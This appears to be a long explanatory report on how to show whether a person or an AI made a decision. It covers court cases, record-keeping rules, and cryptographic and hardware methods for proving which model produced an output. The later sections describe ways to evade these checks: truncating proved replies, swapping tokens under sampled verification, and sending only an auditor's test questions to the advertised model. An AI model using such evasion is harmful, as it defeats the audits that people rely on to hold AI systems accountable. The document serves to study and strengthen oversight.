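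A later case against Uber concerned decisions with no reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 because its systems had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. The CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in its statement *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority also found that software sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings. But Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent removals and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has appealed, so a court may have to establish whether anyone looked at those accounts.

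In the Uber cases, the drivers gained from showing that no person had really decided, but an Australian taxpayer lost for the same reason in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The tax office had told Mr Pintarich in a December 2014 letter that it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which according to the letter included an estimated interest charge. He paid, but the tax office then told him that he still owed the interest. An officer had entered details into a system that produced letters from a template, and had not checked the finished letter before it went out.

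Two of the three judges held that a decision normally requires both a conclusion reached by a mental process and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but no official had concluded that the tax office should give up the interest, so there was no decision for Mr Pintarich to rely on. Justice Kerr dissented, observing that automated systems were making it unexceptional for complex decisions to come about without human thought, so the legal idea of a decision had to adapt. He also thought it would undermine administrative law if officials could issue something that looked like a decision and later disown it because nobody had thought it through. In his view, whether there was a decision should depend on the facts and context of each case.

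The software in *Pintarich* only filled in a template, unlike a modern AI that assesses a claim. Still, under the majority's reasoning, the more an agency automates and the less its staff think about a case, the weaker the argument that there is a decision anyone can enforce or challenge. Parliament can avoid this problem by attributing the computer's output to a person. Australia's Migration Act, for example, treats certain decisions by an approved computer program as the minister's own. Such a clause makes clear who is legally responsible for the decision, but doesn't establish whether a person or the program actually made it.

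In *Walquist v Commissioner* (2019), the US Tax Court had to decide whether a penalty needed a supervisor's approval. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) generally cannot impose a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who proposed it approves it in writing, but penalties "automatically calculated through electronic means" are exempt. The Walquists had not answered the letters about their tax return, and IRS software can process such a case without an examiner until the taxpayer replies. The software calculated a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax and issued the formal notice without an examiner reviewing the penalty.

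The court upheld the penalty because a program had determined it without a human examiner, which exempted it from the approval requirement. The absence of a person helped the agency here, whereas under Article 22 it would have triggered restrictions. The software applied a percentage set by statute, so the case offers only limited guidance for disputes over systems that exercise something closer to judgement. The facts were also unusually simple, because there was no reviewer whose attention the court had to assess.

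### Who has to prove what

The outcome of these cases depended heavily on who had to produce evidence. The Uber drivers could not find out what happened in Kraków, so the appeal court expected Uber to explain its staff's role and ruled against the company when the explanation was inadequate. In US tax cases, too, the IRS has to produce evidence to support a penalty against an individual, and in *Walquist* it did so by showing how its software worked. Mr Pintarich had a harder task because he was asserting that a decision existed, and the best evidence about an officer's state of mind came from the tax office.

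A person who suspects that software made a decision about them can start by requesting an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far changes in her data would have led to a different result might be.

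Such an explanation resembles a counterfactual audit that changes the customer's data. It can show that she would have passed the check with one fewer unpaid bill, but not whether an employee who saw the failed check would ever have approved her anyway. To find that out, somebody has to change the result the employee sees while keeping the customer's data the same.

Companies often reply that their methods are trade secrets, but after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* they may not refuse on that ground alone. They must submit the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

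Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Dutch rulings, points out that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal confined this right to solely automated decisions. A company that says a human decided can therefore withhold information that might show the human's role to be nominal. In the Uber case, the fourth driver, whose dismissal the court treated as a human decision, also failed in his claim for information. Metikoš argues for the wider reading that Austria's regulator adopted in 2020, when it granted an explanation although the decision was not fully automated. The EU's AI Act, which legislators completed after he wrote, includes a right to an explanation of some decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output. It also requires high-risk systems to keep logs.

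For the drivers who did qualify, the Amsterdam court required information on the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons. Drivers had to sue again to get that information. The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that in October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers, and imposed €584,000 in penalties plus €4,000 for each further day. Even for a driver who wins, a court order can come too late if he needs his income back.

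The EU's new Product Liability Directive has a more useful penalty for failing to disclose evidence. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who has suffered harm and presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions with evidence.

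These rules could help a patient injured by a medical AI, but not a borrower whose only loss was a loan, because the directive compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. They also don't settle whether a doctor who signed off on the AI's advice had considered it. A companion proposal on AI liability would have made that question decisive, since it was not meant to cover harm from a human decision on which the AI had only advised. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

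Without disclosure, claimants must rely on what they can see from outside, such as the speed of a rejection, which features in the US lawsuit *Mobley v Workday*. Regulators can investigate more easily because they can demand internal documents. The ICO advises organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision, which would give both sides evidence beyond the signature.

### Whether a show of review is enough

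A company that wants to avoid Article 22 can pay people to sign off on automated decisions. Green makes this complaint about oversight policies in general, and it also applies to the tests described here, because many of their criteria are easy to stage. A company can give reviewers authority they never use, put them through a training course and schedule a short interview with every driver. Uber's written procedure was enough to persuade the district court in 2021.

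Regulators say that a staged human review has no legal effect. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes EU guidelines saying that organisations cannot escape Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". To identify empty reviews, it suggests asking whether reviewers have information that the algorithm lacks, whether they can correct or disregard its data, and how exactly they can go against it. In one of its examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment that day. If reviewers, whatever their job title, have no room for such judgements, the decision may still be solely automated.

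The ICO sets a lower bar in a similar example. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and a personnel manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement. It does not say whether the manager knew anything beyond the system's data or ever decided against a warning, so Sam could describe his own work in much the same words.

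Even under a strict definition, someone has to find out what reviewers actually do, and much of the available information comes from the organisations themselves. In surveys cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024, though the figure was 10% for large firms. Among organisations that use AI, 84% said they checked its outputs and 2% reported no oversight. The ICO notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support", and infers that automated decisions are rare because many systems keep some human involvement. Its own recruitment study gives reason to doubt that inference, since most of the employers in it would have described their systems the same way.

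Changing the legal consequences of calling a decision automated may do more good than refining the test for whether it is. Since February 2026, a UK employer has been able to let software reject candidates openly, provided it tells them about the decision and allows them to respond, contest the result and have a person intervene. The ICO presents this as a choice between applying those safeguards and giving every candidate a real human review. An employer with a lawful way to automate has less reason to pretend that its managers decide. It still has some reason, because explaining rejections and reopening them on request takes more work than having a manager click to approve them.

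## What a record of a decision must contain

The ICO advises organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision, but does not specify what to write down. Signatures are not enough, since Ruth's files and Sam's carry the same ones. Some of the better evidence is soon lost. A year after a refusal, an investigator can still read the claimant's file, but cannot find out what the official's screen showed at the time unless the office saved it.

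### Decision provenance

Computer scientists use "provenance" to mean a record of where data came from and what happened to it. Researchers keep such records so that others can reproduce their results. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose using these records to expose a "decision pipeline": the choices people made when designing the system, the inputs to a decision, the decision itself and its knock-on effects. They compare this to tracing parts through a supply chain. In the benefits office, the pipeline runs from the vendor's income limit to the closed claim, and it may continue into a housing office that relies on the refusal. An investigator who can see the whole pipeline can tell which part to examine closely.

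Several organisations may hold parts of this record, so it helps if they describe events in the same way. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, adopted a common model called PROV in 2013. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define its three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a letter. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity or an entity. A refusal in the benefits office would look like this:

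- The AI's assessment is an activity. It used the employer's payroll file (an entity) and generated the advice (another entity).
- The official's review is a second activity. It used the advice and generated the decision.
- The AI and the official are agents, each associated with one activity. The official acted on behalf of the office, which keeps some responsibility for what she did.

PROV's definition of an agent is loose enough to include a grammar checker, so listing the AI as an agent does not mean it had effective authority. More helpful is PROV's definition of "use", under which an entity cannot have affected an activity before the activity began to use it. If the official wrote down her view at 10:07 and first saw the advice at 10:08, the advice did not shape that view.

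Using something does not prove that it had an influence. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes paint but never puts it on the canvas. An official may similarly open the advice and ignore it. PROV has a separate relation, derivation, for cases where one entity did affect another, but it does not specify how to establish this, so whoever writes the record just asserts it. PROV does allow a record to have its own provenance, so a reader can check who made the assertion.

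### The record for one refused claim

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Cobbe, Lee and Singh list what organisations might record from when they commission a system until someone investigates it. At the decision stage, they recommend recording the model's inputs and outputs, along with what users see and how it is presented. They stress that the record should capture what actually occurs, because daily practice often differs from written procedure.

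Here is what such a record might contain for the claim that was wrongly refused after an employer reported a month's pay twice. The claimant earns €1,200 a month. Because of the duplicate, the AI counts €4,800 over three months instead of €3,600, and calculates a monthly average of €1,600. The income limit in its settings is €1,500.

| Field | Entry for this claim | False claim the field could expose |
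|---|---|---|
| Data and source | Pay of €4,800 over three months, from the employer's file, with March listed twice | The official made her own inquiries |
| Model and settings | Version 4.2, with an income limit of €1,500 set by the vendor | The office chose the criteria |
| Advice and time | "Refuse", 09:14 | The official decided first and the AI only checked her work |
| Official's view before seeing the advice | "Grant", 10:07 | The official had independently reached the same answer as the AI |
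| What the screen showed | From 10:08, "refuse" and an average income of €1,600, without monthly figures | The official checked the pay figures |
| Changes made | None to the advice or the letter | The AI only produced a first draft |
| Reasons | "Income above limit", filled in by the AI | The reasons are the official's own |
| Time of effect | Signed at 10:09; payment system closed the claim at 18:00 | A person approved the refusal before it took effect |

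In this case the last statement would be true, but it would be false if the payment system had closed the claim at 09:15, before the official signed. The same table can also show that an organisation is crediting an AI with people's work, for example if the organisation has advice on file but no record that a model ran.

The most informative entry is the view the official recorded before she saw the advice. She wanted to grant the claim, but signed a refusal a minute after the advice appeared, which strongly suggests that the advice changed the outcome. This doesn't show that she rubber-stamped it, because she may have thought about the €1,600 figure and reasonably believed it. If she had written "refuse" at 10:07, that would be good evidence that she didn't need the AI to reach that answer. Most offices don't ask for a view in advance, so their files lack this evidence.

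The screen entry shows what the official could have noticed. She saw only an average, so she could not have spotted the duplicated payment. An investigator who has her signature but no record of her screen is likely to blame her for missing it. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can mislead in this way about where a problem lies.

How the office captures these entries affects how far an outsider can trust them. Singh and colleagues distinguish disclosed provenance, which programmers write into an application, from observed provenance, which the underlying platform collects by tracking how data moves. If the official ticks a box marked "payslips checked", the tick is disclosed provenance. If the operating system logs whether anyone opened the payslips, the log is observed provenance and can contradict the tick. Observed capture is less likely to miss something but produces far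 more data. Neither method can detect what employees think or intend, so Singh and colleagues expect that somebody will have to record this by hand.

### Naming the person or algorithm behind a trade

Investment firms in the EU already have to report who or what made certain decisions. Since 2018, rules that accompany the financial markets law MiFID II have required them to send regulators a report on each transaction. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) explains that reports include the decision-maker because people and algorithms that make investment decisions may be responsible for market abuse. If the firm was trading for itself or had discretion over a client's money, field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that decided to buy or sell. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm responsible for execution, which includes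 choosing the exchange to send an order to.

A firm has to give each algorithm its own code, use that code consistently and never reuse it for another algorithm. These codes let a regulator collect all the trades that the firm attributes to one algorithm, so they are more useful than a general statement that the firm "uses AI".

Each field has room for only one answer, even when several people or programs took part. If a person and an algorithm are both involved in execution, the firm reports whichever was "primarily responsible", using criteria that it sets in advance. If an algorithm at each of two firms proposes an exchange for every order and a trader clicks to approve it, one firm could report the trader and the other the algorithm under their own criteria, and both would comply. Setting the criteria in advance prevents a firm from picking the more convenient answer after a trade attracts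 attention, but the criteria need not reflect effective authority. The regulation has no matching rule for an investment decision that a person and an algorithm share, which is the case that most resembles an official with an AI adviser.

If a client or another outsider decided how to execute a trade, the firm must enter the code NORE in field 59, according to Better Regulation's *Block 5* (2016), a copy of part of the official guidelines. ESMA (2020), the EU's securities regulator, says that a firm executing a trade through another firm's algorithm must report its own person or algorithm that was primarily responsible for using the supplier's algorithm, and must not enter the supplier's code. The supplier normally reports its algorithm separately. If the supplier has no duty to report, the first firm's entry stays the same, so neither firm's report identifies the algorithm that executed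 the trade.

The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU and is now simplifying them. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026) describes a new code, NPEX, that lets trading venues report that a person made the decision without identifying them. According to PwC, the code is for venues that report on behalf of firms outside the regime. A regulator who doubts such an entry will have no name in the report to follow up. In the EU, ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence* (2026) lists optional fields that supervisors should stop prioritising, mostly because nobody uses them or the information is available elsewhere. Fields 57 and 59 are not on the list.

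### Recording who was driving

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver steering. Each car with such a system must have a recorder called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. It logs every time the system switches on or off, and whether it switched off because the driver pressed a button, turned the wheel or used a pedal. It also logs the system's requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions. Every entry has a date and a time accurate to one second, and investigators can retrieve the software version. The manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation.

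The recorder is firmer evidence than the label on a trade because it logs events as they happen, so the manufacturer doesn't choose afterwards who was primarily responsible. Control of a car also passes between the system and the driver at identifiable moments. If a car crashes at 14:03:07, an investigator can usually establish whether the system was on at that second.

Knowing who was in control can still mislead an investigator who looks at nothing else. A driver who grabs the wheel just before a collision was formally in control at impact, like the pilots Elish describes. The recorder also logs requests to take over, so it shows whether the driver had ten seconds' warning or none. It does not show what the driver could see or what they understood in that time.

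A benefits decision has no such handover. In the example, the AI produced the answer at 09:14 and the official adopted it at 10:09. An office could imitate the car recorder by logging who had the file at each moment. The log would correctly show that the official had the file when she signed, but that would establish only that she had formal authority.

### Platforms' statements about moderation

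The EU's Digital Services Act has produced the largest public collection of statements about whether decisions were automated. When an online platform removes a post or restricts an account, Article 17 requires it to give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include information on any use of automation in making the decision and on whether software detected the content. All but small platforms also send their statements to a public database run by the European Commission, where they label each decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated.

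In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2024), Drolsbach and Pröllochs examined 156 million of these statements, covering two months. Platforms reported using automated means to detect and decide on most of the content, but X, formerly Twitter, reported relying solely on people.

In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) compared all 353 million such statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable fraction of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. X's statements recorded no automated decisions, but its transparency report described automated enforcement of its rules.

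A contradiction between two of a company's own accounts shows that at least one is wrong or uses different definitions, but not which one. Agreement would not prove much either, since a company can repeat the same mistake in both places. The middle label, "partially automated", is also ambiguous. It could describe a moderator who studies every post that software flags, or one who approves the software's removals in bulk. The database is still valuable because anyone can download it and look for contradictions, whereas only regulators see the reports on financial trades.

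### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act has the broadest logging rules of any of these laws. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used to assess benefit claims, job applicants and borrowers. Three articles divide up the work:

- Article 12 requires the system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates.
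- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs that are under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for the logs under its control. It must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

For most systems, Article 12 does not require the log to identify the reviewer. Nor does it specifically require a record of what she saw, what she thought before seeing the advice, or what she changed. A benefits office could log every output of its AI, record nothing about the official except her signature, and still comply. The one exception is systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must record when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a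 match, and the people who verified the result. The Act generally requires two people to confirm such a match before anyone acts on it, but the log does not have to show how they reached their conclusion.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits, recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery.

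Six months may also be too short. The Dutch regulator fined Uber about four years after the last suspension in question, and an organisation that kept its logs for only the minimum period would have deleted them long before then. ESMA notes that investment firms must keep their records for five years.

### What a full record still misses

The people who fill in a decision record often have an interest in what it shows. Singh and colleagues point out that the information concerns responsibilities that can have serious consequences, and that it can also clear someone of blame. Tamper-evident logs can show whether anyone altered an entry later, but not whether the entry was true when it was written. Labels such as "human decision" are especially weak evidence, because the organisation decides what the label means and when to use it.

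A click is better, since it at least shows that something happened at a certain time. Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, asks what an organisation could prove six months after a clinician overrode an AI's recommendation. Many could show that the override took place, but far fewer could show what the clinician saw, how confident the AI appeared, or whether there was still time to intervene. Phiri promotes her own record-keeping framework and offers no figures, but the problem is real. In one reply, Royce Priem separates facts that an organisation can look up later from those that exist only at the moment of decision. What the clinician saw is the second kind, so it is lost unless the system records it at the time.

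Asking reviewers for reasons helps only if they give their own. Another participant, Mototsugu Shiraki, notes that people can rewrite a rationale afterwards to match the outcome, and that "clinical judgment" can justify almost anything. Software can check that a reviewer filled in the box, but it cannot supply reasons that nobody recorded. The AI may also have written the stated reasons, as in the benefits example, so the record should note who or what wrote them.

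Some of the strongest influences on a reviewer never pass through the system. A manager might tell officials at a Monday meeting that anyone who overrides the AI more than five times a week will have to explain why. The log would make it look as if officials freely agreed with the advice. Conversely, a supervisor might phone to say that a certain claimant must be refused, and the official would enter a refusal that appears to be her own. An investigator needs emails, performance targets and interviews with staff to find such instructions. Cobbe and colleagues recommend keeping staff training details and operating procedures, along with documents from the commissioning stage such as board minutes. These can show what the organisation wanted from its reviewers, though a spoken order may leave no trace.

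Records also get lost between companies. Norval, Cobbe and Singh explain in *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) that data flows often become invisible once they cross from one organisation to another. A developer who uses another company's model may not know how it works or how reliable it is. According to Jankov and Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), a business that has to explain a decision often has logs of the AI service's inputs and outputs, but not of the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds that shaped the result. If the supplier has since updated the model, a business without version records may be unable to tell which configuration produced the disputed outcome.

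In the benefits office, this would remove the second row of the table. The office would know that the AI advised "refuse" but not that the vendor had set the limit at €1,500. The AI Act does not close this gap, because each company keeps only the logs under its own control. Cobbe and colleagues suggest using the purchase contract to secure ways to audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. A small office buying from a large vendor may lack the bargaining power to get such a clause.

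Even a sparse record is useful if it connects the companies involved. Norval and colleagues give the example of a record showing only that one organisation used another's online service and passed the result to a third. A claimant's lawyer would know from this whom to ask, although the record would not explain the result.

### Cost and privacy

Organisations have reasonable objections to keeping all this. Cobbe and colleagues accept that recording everything is often impractical because it takes so much storage. It can also make investigation harder, since an investigator who receives millions of entries may never find the few that matter. An organisation with something to hide might even deliberately hand over too much.

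Financial reporting gives some idea of the cost of requiring records to follow a common format and go to an authority. Linklaters' *ESMA’s final report proposes annual net cost savings* (2026) puts the annual running costs of the EU's three main transaction reporting regimes at between €1 billion and €4.2 billion. In the UK, the FCA's *PS26/15* (2026) cuts the number of fields in a transaction report from 65 to 52 from April 2028. The regulator expects its package of changes, which also removes some products from the regime, to save firms more than £100 million a year. These sums cover entire reports, and only a few fields concern the decision-maker, so they don't show the cost of recording the decision-maker alone. Firms also spend much of the money on reporting the same trade several times and adapting to new rules. An office that kept its own records and produced them on request would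 avoid most of that expense.

Cobbe and colleagues answer the objection about volume by recommending targeted records. The information should be accurate, proportionate, and relevant and comprehensible to the people who will ask for it. The eight rows in the benefits example would take up very little space for each claim. The office could also store the version of the page layout and the values displayed, instead of filming the official's screen, and rebuild the screen if someone appealed.

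Some evidence also suggests that organisations can turn such records into explanations with modest effort. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, worked with a credit rating agency and a local education authority on two scenarios, a refused credit card and a child's school place. Their software converted an application's logs into PROV records and used these to fill in prepared sentences. They avoided generative AI because an explanation required by law must not contain false statements. In the fastest case they measured, writing the explanations took two hours of development time per sentence, and the software could then reuse each sentence for every applicant. That figure comes from the people who designed the method, and it assumes that the application already logs the right things, which is harder for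 an office that has never recorded what its officials see.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. A full record of a benefits decision contains the claimant's income, perhaps her health, and an official's comments about both. Cobbe and colleagues warn that a leak could especially harm vulnerable people, and that the data may be of interest to police or surveillance programmes. They recommend encryption, access controls and a log of everyone who opens the records. Singh and colleagues add that an organisation could restrict access but let a regulator see the records in certain circumstances.

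Officials also have privacy interests, and a system that stores their first impressions, their changes of mind and every page they open could easily become a tool for monitoring performance. If it does, an official has good reason to enter "refuse" as her initial view whenever she expects the AI to recommend refusal, which makes the most informative entry in the record worthless. An office can reduce this risk by withholding the entries from line managers and releasing them only for audits and appeals. It could also ask for initial views on only a random sample of claims. That would be enough to estimate how often officials change their minds after seeing the AI's advice, but claimants outside the sample would have no such entry to rely on.

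## Proving that a given model produced a given output

An office that keeps its own decision records can rewrite them. After a claimant appeals, the benefits office could change the official's first view from "grant" to "refuse", so that she appears to have agreed with the AI all along. It could also credit the advice to one AI when a cheaper one, or a clerk, wrote it. Several tools let people who do not trust the office detect such false records.

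### Making later edits visible

Most of these tools rely on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same string, called its hash. Changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

In a hash chain, every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the office edits entry 400, the hash stored in entry 401 no longer matches. Correcting that hash changes entry 401, so the hash in entry 402 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. The office could still rewrite everything from entry 400 onwards, so somebody outside has to keep a copy of the latest hash. A regulator who receives one hash every evening can detect any later change to the entries it covers.

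A Merkle tree lets a claimant check her own entry without seeing anyone else's. The office hashes each of its 1,000 entries, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. This takes ten rounds. After publishing the root, the office can show a claimant that her entry was included by giving her the entry and ten other hashes. She uses them to recompute the root and checks that it matches the published one.

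Neither structure reveals an entry that was false from the start or an event that nobody logged. The office can also edit its records until it hands over the hash, so if it does this monthly, it has up to a month to alter them.

### Fixing the rule before the cases arrive

Hashes can also stop an office from changing its rule to suit a particular claimant. Before any claims arrive, the office publishes a hash of the rule, called a commitment. If it hashed the words "income limit €1,500" alone, anyone could discover the limit by trying every plausible value until one matched. The office therefore adds a long random number before hashing, and later reveals the rule and the number together, perhaps only to a court. The limit stays secret until then, and the office cannot find a different limit and number that match the published hash.

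*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) includes commitments among the technical tools for "procedural regularity", which roughly means applying the same procedure to everyone. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the idea to surveillance, where publishing the details could alert the target. Under its scheme, judges, police and companies publish commitments to their surveillance actions and then prove that they acted consistently, without revealing what they did.

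An office could still cheat by committing to two income limits and later revealing whichever one suits it. A public register that accepts only one commitment for each system and period would prevent this. A commitment does not show that the rule is fair or that the office applied it.

### Proofs that a committed model gave the answer

A commitment can also cover an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. It fixes which model the office has promised to use, but someone still has to show that this model returned "refuse" for a particular claim. A cryptographic proof of inference can show this. (Inference means running a trained model on an input.)

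Running a model involves a long series of additions, multiplications and table look-ups. The provider records the result of every step and commits to all of them. A checker could repeat every step, but that would take as long as running the model and require the weights, which many companies keep secret.

Proof systems avoid this with algebra. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if a checker picks one of a billion points at random, the lines almost certainly differ there. More complicated curves can cross more often, but only at a limited number of points. The system encodes the recorded steps as such curves, so that one false step changes the result almost everywhere. The checker needs to test only a few random points. The provider has to derive those points from a hash of the results it has already committed to, so it cannot choose points that miss a false step. A zero-knowledge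 proof also masks the values at these points, so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

Three systems from November 2026 show what such proofs now require. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve. Razzaq explains in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) that the provider commits to the weights once, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, and then proves each request separately. According to Constantin's *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), researchers had only once before proved an output of the 400-billion-parameter model on which Anthropic tested FlashProve. That earlier proof took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The other two systems come from Solberg's *Sable* (2026) and Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026).

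| System | Model size | Proving time on one GPU | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 17 billion | About 110 tokens a second, with at most 1,024 tokens per request | 19 MB |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds for one proof | 8 MB |

FlashProve takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own model takes to run. At public GPU rental prices, a 4,096-token Sable proof costs 6.4 cents. Checking a FlashProve or Sable proof takes about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor.

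The proofs differ in how much of a reply they cover. Solberg notes that FlashProve by default checks only one token, the one the model rates most probable. That may be enough for a one-word answer. But FlashProve also accepts a shortened reply as if it were complete, so an office could cut "Refuse, unless March was counted twice" down to "Refuse" and still have a valid proof. Sable checks every token and whether the reply is complete. However, it does not hide the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

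FlashProve and Sable also change the model they prove. AI models normally calculate with fractions that the computer rounds after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Both systems avoid this by proving a version of the model that uses whole numbers. In Solberg's tests on a large sample of text, the whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model predicted the same next token as the original at 86% of positions. It scored 81.8% on a standard knowledge test, against 83.2% for the original. An office that wants these proofs therefore has to use the whole-number version for its actual decisions, because a proof about that version does not establish what the original would have answered.

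FlashProve-Next keeps the original arithmetic and checks a random sample of the steps, allowing for small rounding errors. Song designed it mainly to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model. Under the default settings, a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Changing "grant" to "refuse" may take only one token, so the check would give a claimant little protection against an altered decision.

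The software may also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team checked FlashProve's security argument with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, as Pogorelec reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

Faster methods check less of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values but reveals only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, while a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds. The faster method also reveals the weights along the path, and checking one path could miss a change made elsewhere.

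### Attestation and an AI with its own account

Secure hardware removes the need to prove every calculation. The chip isolates a program so that even the machine's administrator cannot alter it while it runs. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program by its hash. An outsider can build the program from its published source code, hash the result and compare that hash with the one in the attestation. The signature traces to the chip's manufacturer.

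In October 2024, developers from Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport, a project linked to the research group Flashbots, used this method to give an AI agent called TEE_HEE its own account on X. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes the agent. The developers wanted to rule out a person secretly writing the posts, which is hard to do if they know the password, because nobody could check a promise to forget it.

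The developers gave the program an email account and an X account, and the program then locked them out:

1. It checked that the email account had no recovery options, and changed its password to one generated inside the secure hardware.
2. It changed the X password in the same way and linked the X account to that email address.
3. It removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all existing sessions.
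4. It produced an attestation containing the account's name.

The program then posted every 30 minutes. Because it produced the attestation only after changing the passwords, anyone who trusted the chip and had read the code could conclude that the developers were locked out, without having to take their word for it.

The attestation does not prove that an AI wrote the posts, because it covered the program that posted them but not the language model, which ran outside the secure hardware. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to various models, and Nous Research acknowledges that it had to trust OpenRouter to run the models faithfully. A person at that end could in principle have typed a reply, and the program would have posted it, though there is no sign that anybody did.

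The developers also kept some control. They had written the program that decided when to post and what to ask the model. For the first seven days, they could stop the account from posting by switching off the machine, but they could not log in and write a post themselves. After that, the program would release the passwords to them.

Song points out that attestation shifts trust to the manufacturer's keys and software, and to the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from indirect clues such as power use. The office under suspicion may have the machine in its own building, where it could attempt such attacks. Attestation also requires particular hardware, which excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

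### Rerunning the model and testing for substitution

An auditor who has the weights, the full input and the seed can run the model again. The seed is the starting value for the model's random choices between probable tokens. The rerun may still differ slightly because of rounding, particularly if the server originally processed the request alongside others, and one changed token can alter everything after it. Auditors therefore often compare the model's intermediate values and allow a small tolerance, instead of requiring the same text.

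Customers of a commercial AI service usually have neither the weights nor the seed, but they can still look for signs that the provider has substituted another model. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that needs only the text the service returns and a copy of the advertised model. The auditor uses the copy to calculate the probability of each token in the text. A different model will tend to produce tokens to which the advertised model assigns a low probability.

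Substitution is harder to detect if the provider uses a cheaper model for only some requests. If it does this for 5% of requests, the advertised model handles 950 of the benefits office's 1,000 claims, and an auditor has to distinguish the effect of the other 50 from the normal variation in that model's answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes other ways to evade detection, such as recognising an auditor's test questions and sending only those to the advertised model.

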